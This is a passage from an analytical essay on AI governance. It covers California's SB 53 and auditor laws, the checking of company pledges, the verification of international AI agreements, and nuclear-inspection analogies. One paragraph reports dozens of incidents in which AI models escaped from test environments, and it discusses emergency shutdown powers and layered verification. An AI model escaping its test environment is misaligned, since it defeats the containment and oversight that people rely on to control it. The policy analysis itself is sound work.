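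Downs and colleagues would probably call these laws shallow. Brookings says that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claim to do, and that Anthropic endorsed it partly for this reason. The penalties are also small. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.002% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $1.5 billion.

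But a shallow law can become deeper without any change to its text. If competition would otherwise have led developers to abandon a safety test by 2028, a law that merely copied 2025 practice would keep them running it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends this kind of law, arguing that compulsory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The pledges' influence is harder to judge. CSIS attributes the similarity between the texts largely to the same companies, academics and campaign groups working on all of them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported California's vetoed 2024 bill and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. The laws therefore do not each provide separate evidence that the Seoul pledges worked. The pledges probably helped by giving legislators wording that companies had already accepted.

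California may soon go further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports the recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November, after dozens of incidents in which models escaped from test environments. The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Months earlier, CSIS had written that the kill switch had lost support. These are only recommendations, and one Californian bill has already lost its requirement for outside evaluation. The state has perhaps an even chance of enacting such a requirement by the end of 2028. If it does, and developers can't easily avoid the requirement, the first prediction will look too pessimistic for California, where it matters most.

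### Proposals for checking AI pledges

The companies' 2023 pledges to the White House came with no system for monitoring them. Wang and colleagues propose three changes for future pledges. First, each pledge should state its goal and the evidence that would show it has been met. Second, it should suit the company, since a promise to protect model weights means little from a firm that hardly develops models. Third, companies should report, for example after six months, what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. Most compliance checks leave out that last question, though companies have an incentive to overstate how much a pledge changed their behavior.

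Two California laws from September 2026 cover AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state accredit independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and forbids them to evaluate their own earlier work. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, though an audit can reduce their legal liability. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the governor also asked experts to consider placing verifiers inside the laboratories. Gujarat's experience suggests going further by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common pool, because an auditor with no formal conflict of interest may still want next year's contract.

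Agreements between states need checks that can withstand a government determined to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade such checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification that cover each other's weak points. It considers how to find back doors in chips, how to account for data centres' computation, and how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments.

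The arithmetic of the clearance chain helps inspectors when there are several layers. If each of six layers has a 30% chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, at least one catches it 88% of the time (1 − 0.7⁶). But independence is again a weak assumption, because a state that controls the building, the staff and the chips could defeat several layers at once.

### Nuclear inspectors and other models

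*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for enforceable AI rules, because both combine legal duties with technical inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the nuclear inspections.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses three objections to an "IAEA for AI": governments don't agree about the danger as they did when the IAEA began in 1957, AI is intangible software, and the IAEA has failed. It replies to the first that the AI summits and international scientific reports will help build agreement, but this has become less convincing because the later summits paid less attention to risk. It answers the third more convincingly, citing assessments that the IAEA has been good at monitoring and at building consensus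 on safeguards. AI software is intangible, as the second objection says, but it runs on physical chips in data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws on both inspection regimes for ways to check hardware, but warns that each analogy has significant limits.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, depends heavily on private companies and develops unpredictably. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance, because failures are instructive too. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Rivals may likewise refuse an AI agreement that locks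 in one country's lead. Hatz's argument is a good reason to study nuclear history, but a weaker reason to copy the IAEA.

Another proposal would model an international AI organisation on the bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025) draws on the World Health Organization's regulations, among other models. Two of these models have worrying records. Countries have found the rules of the Financial Action Task Force, the money laundering body, much easier to adopt than to apply, and states tend to rate their own readiness for health emergencies more highly than outside experts do. A new AI body would do better to start with outside tests of what agencies and companies do, and to check which laws countries have passed later.
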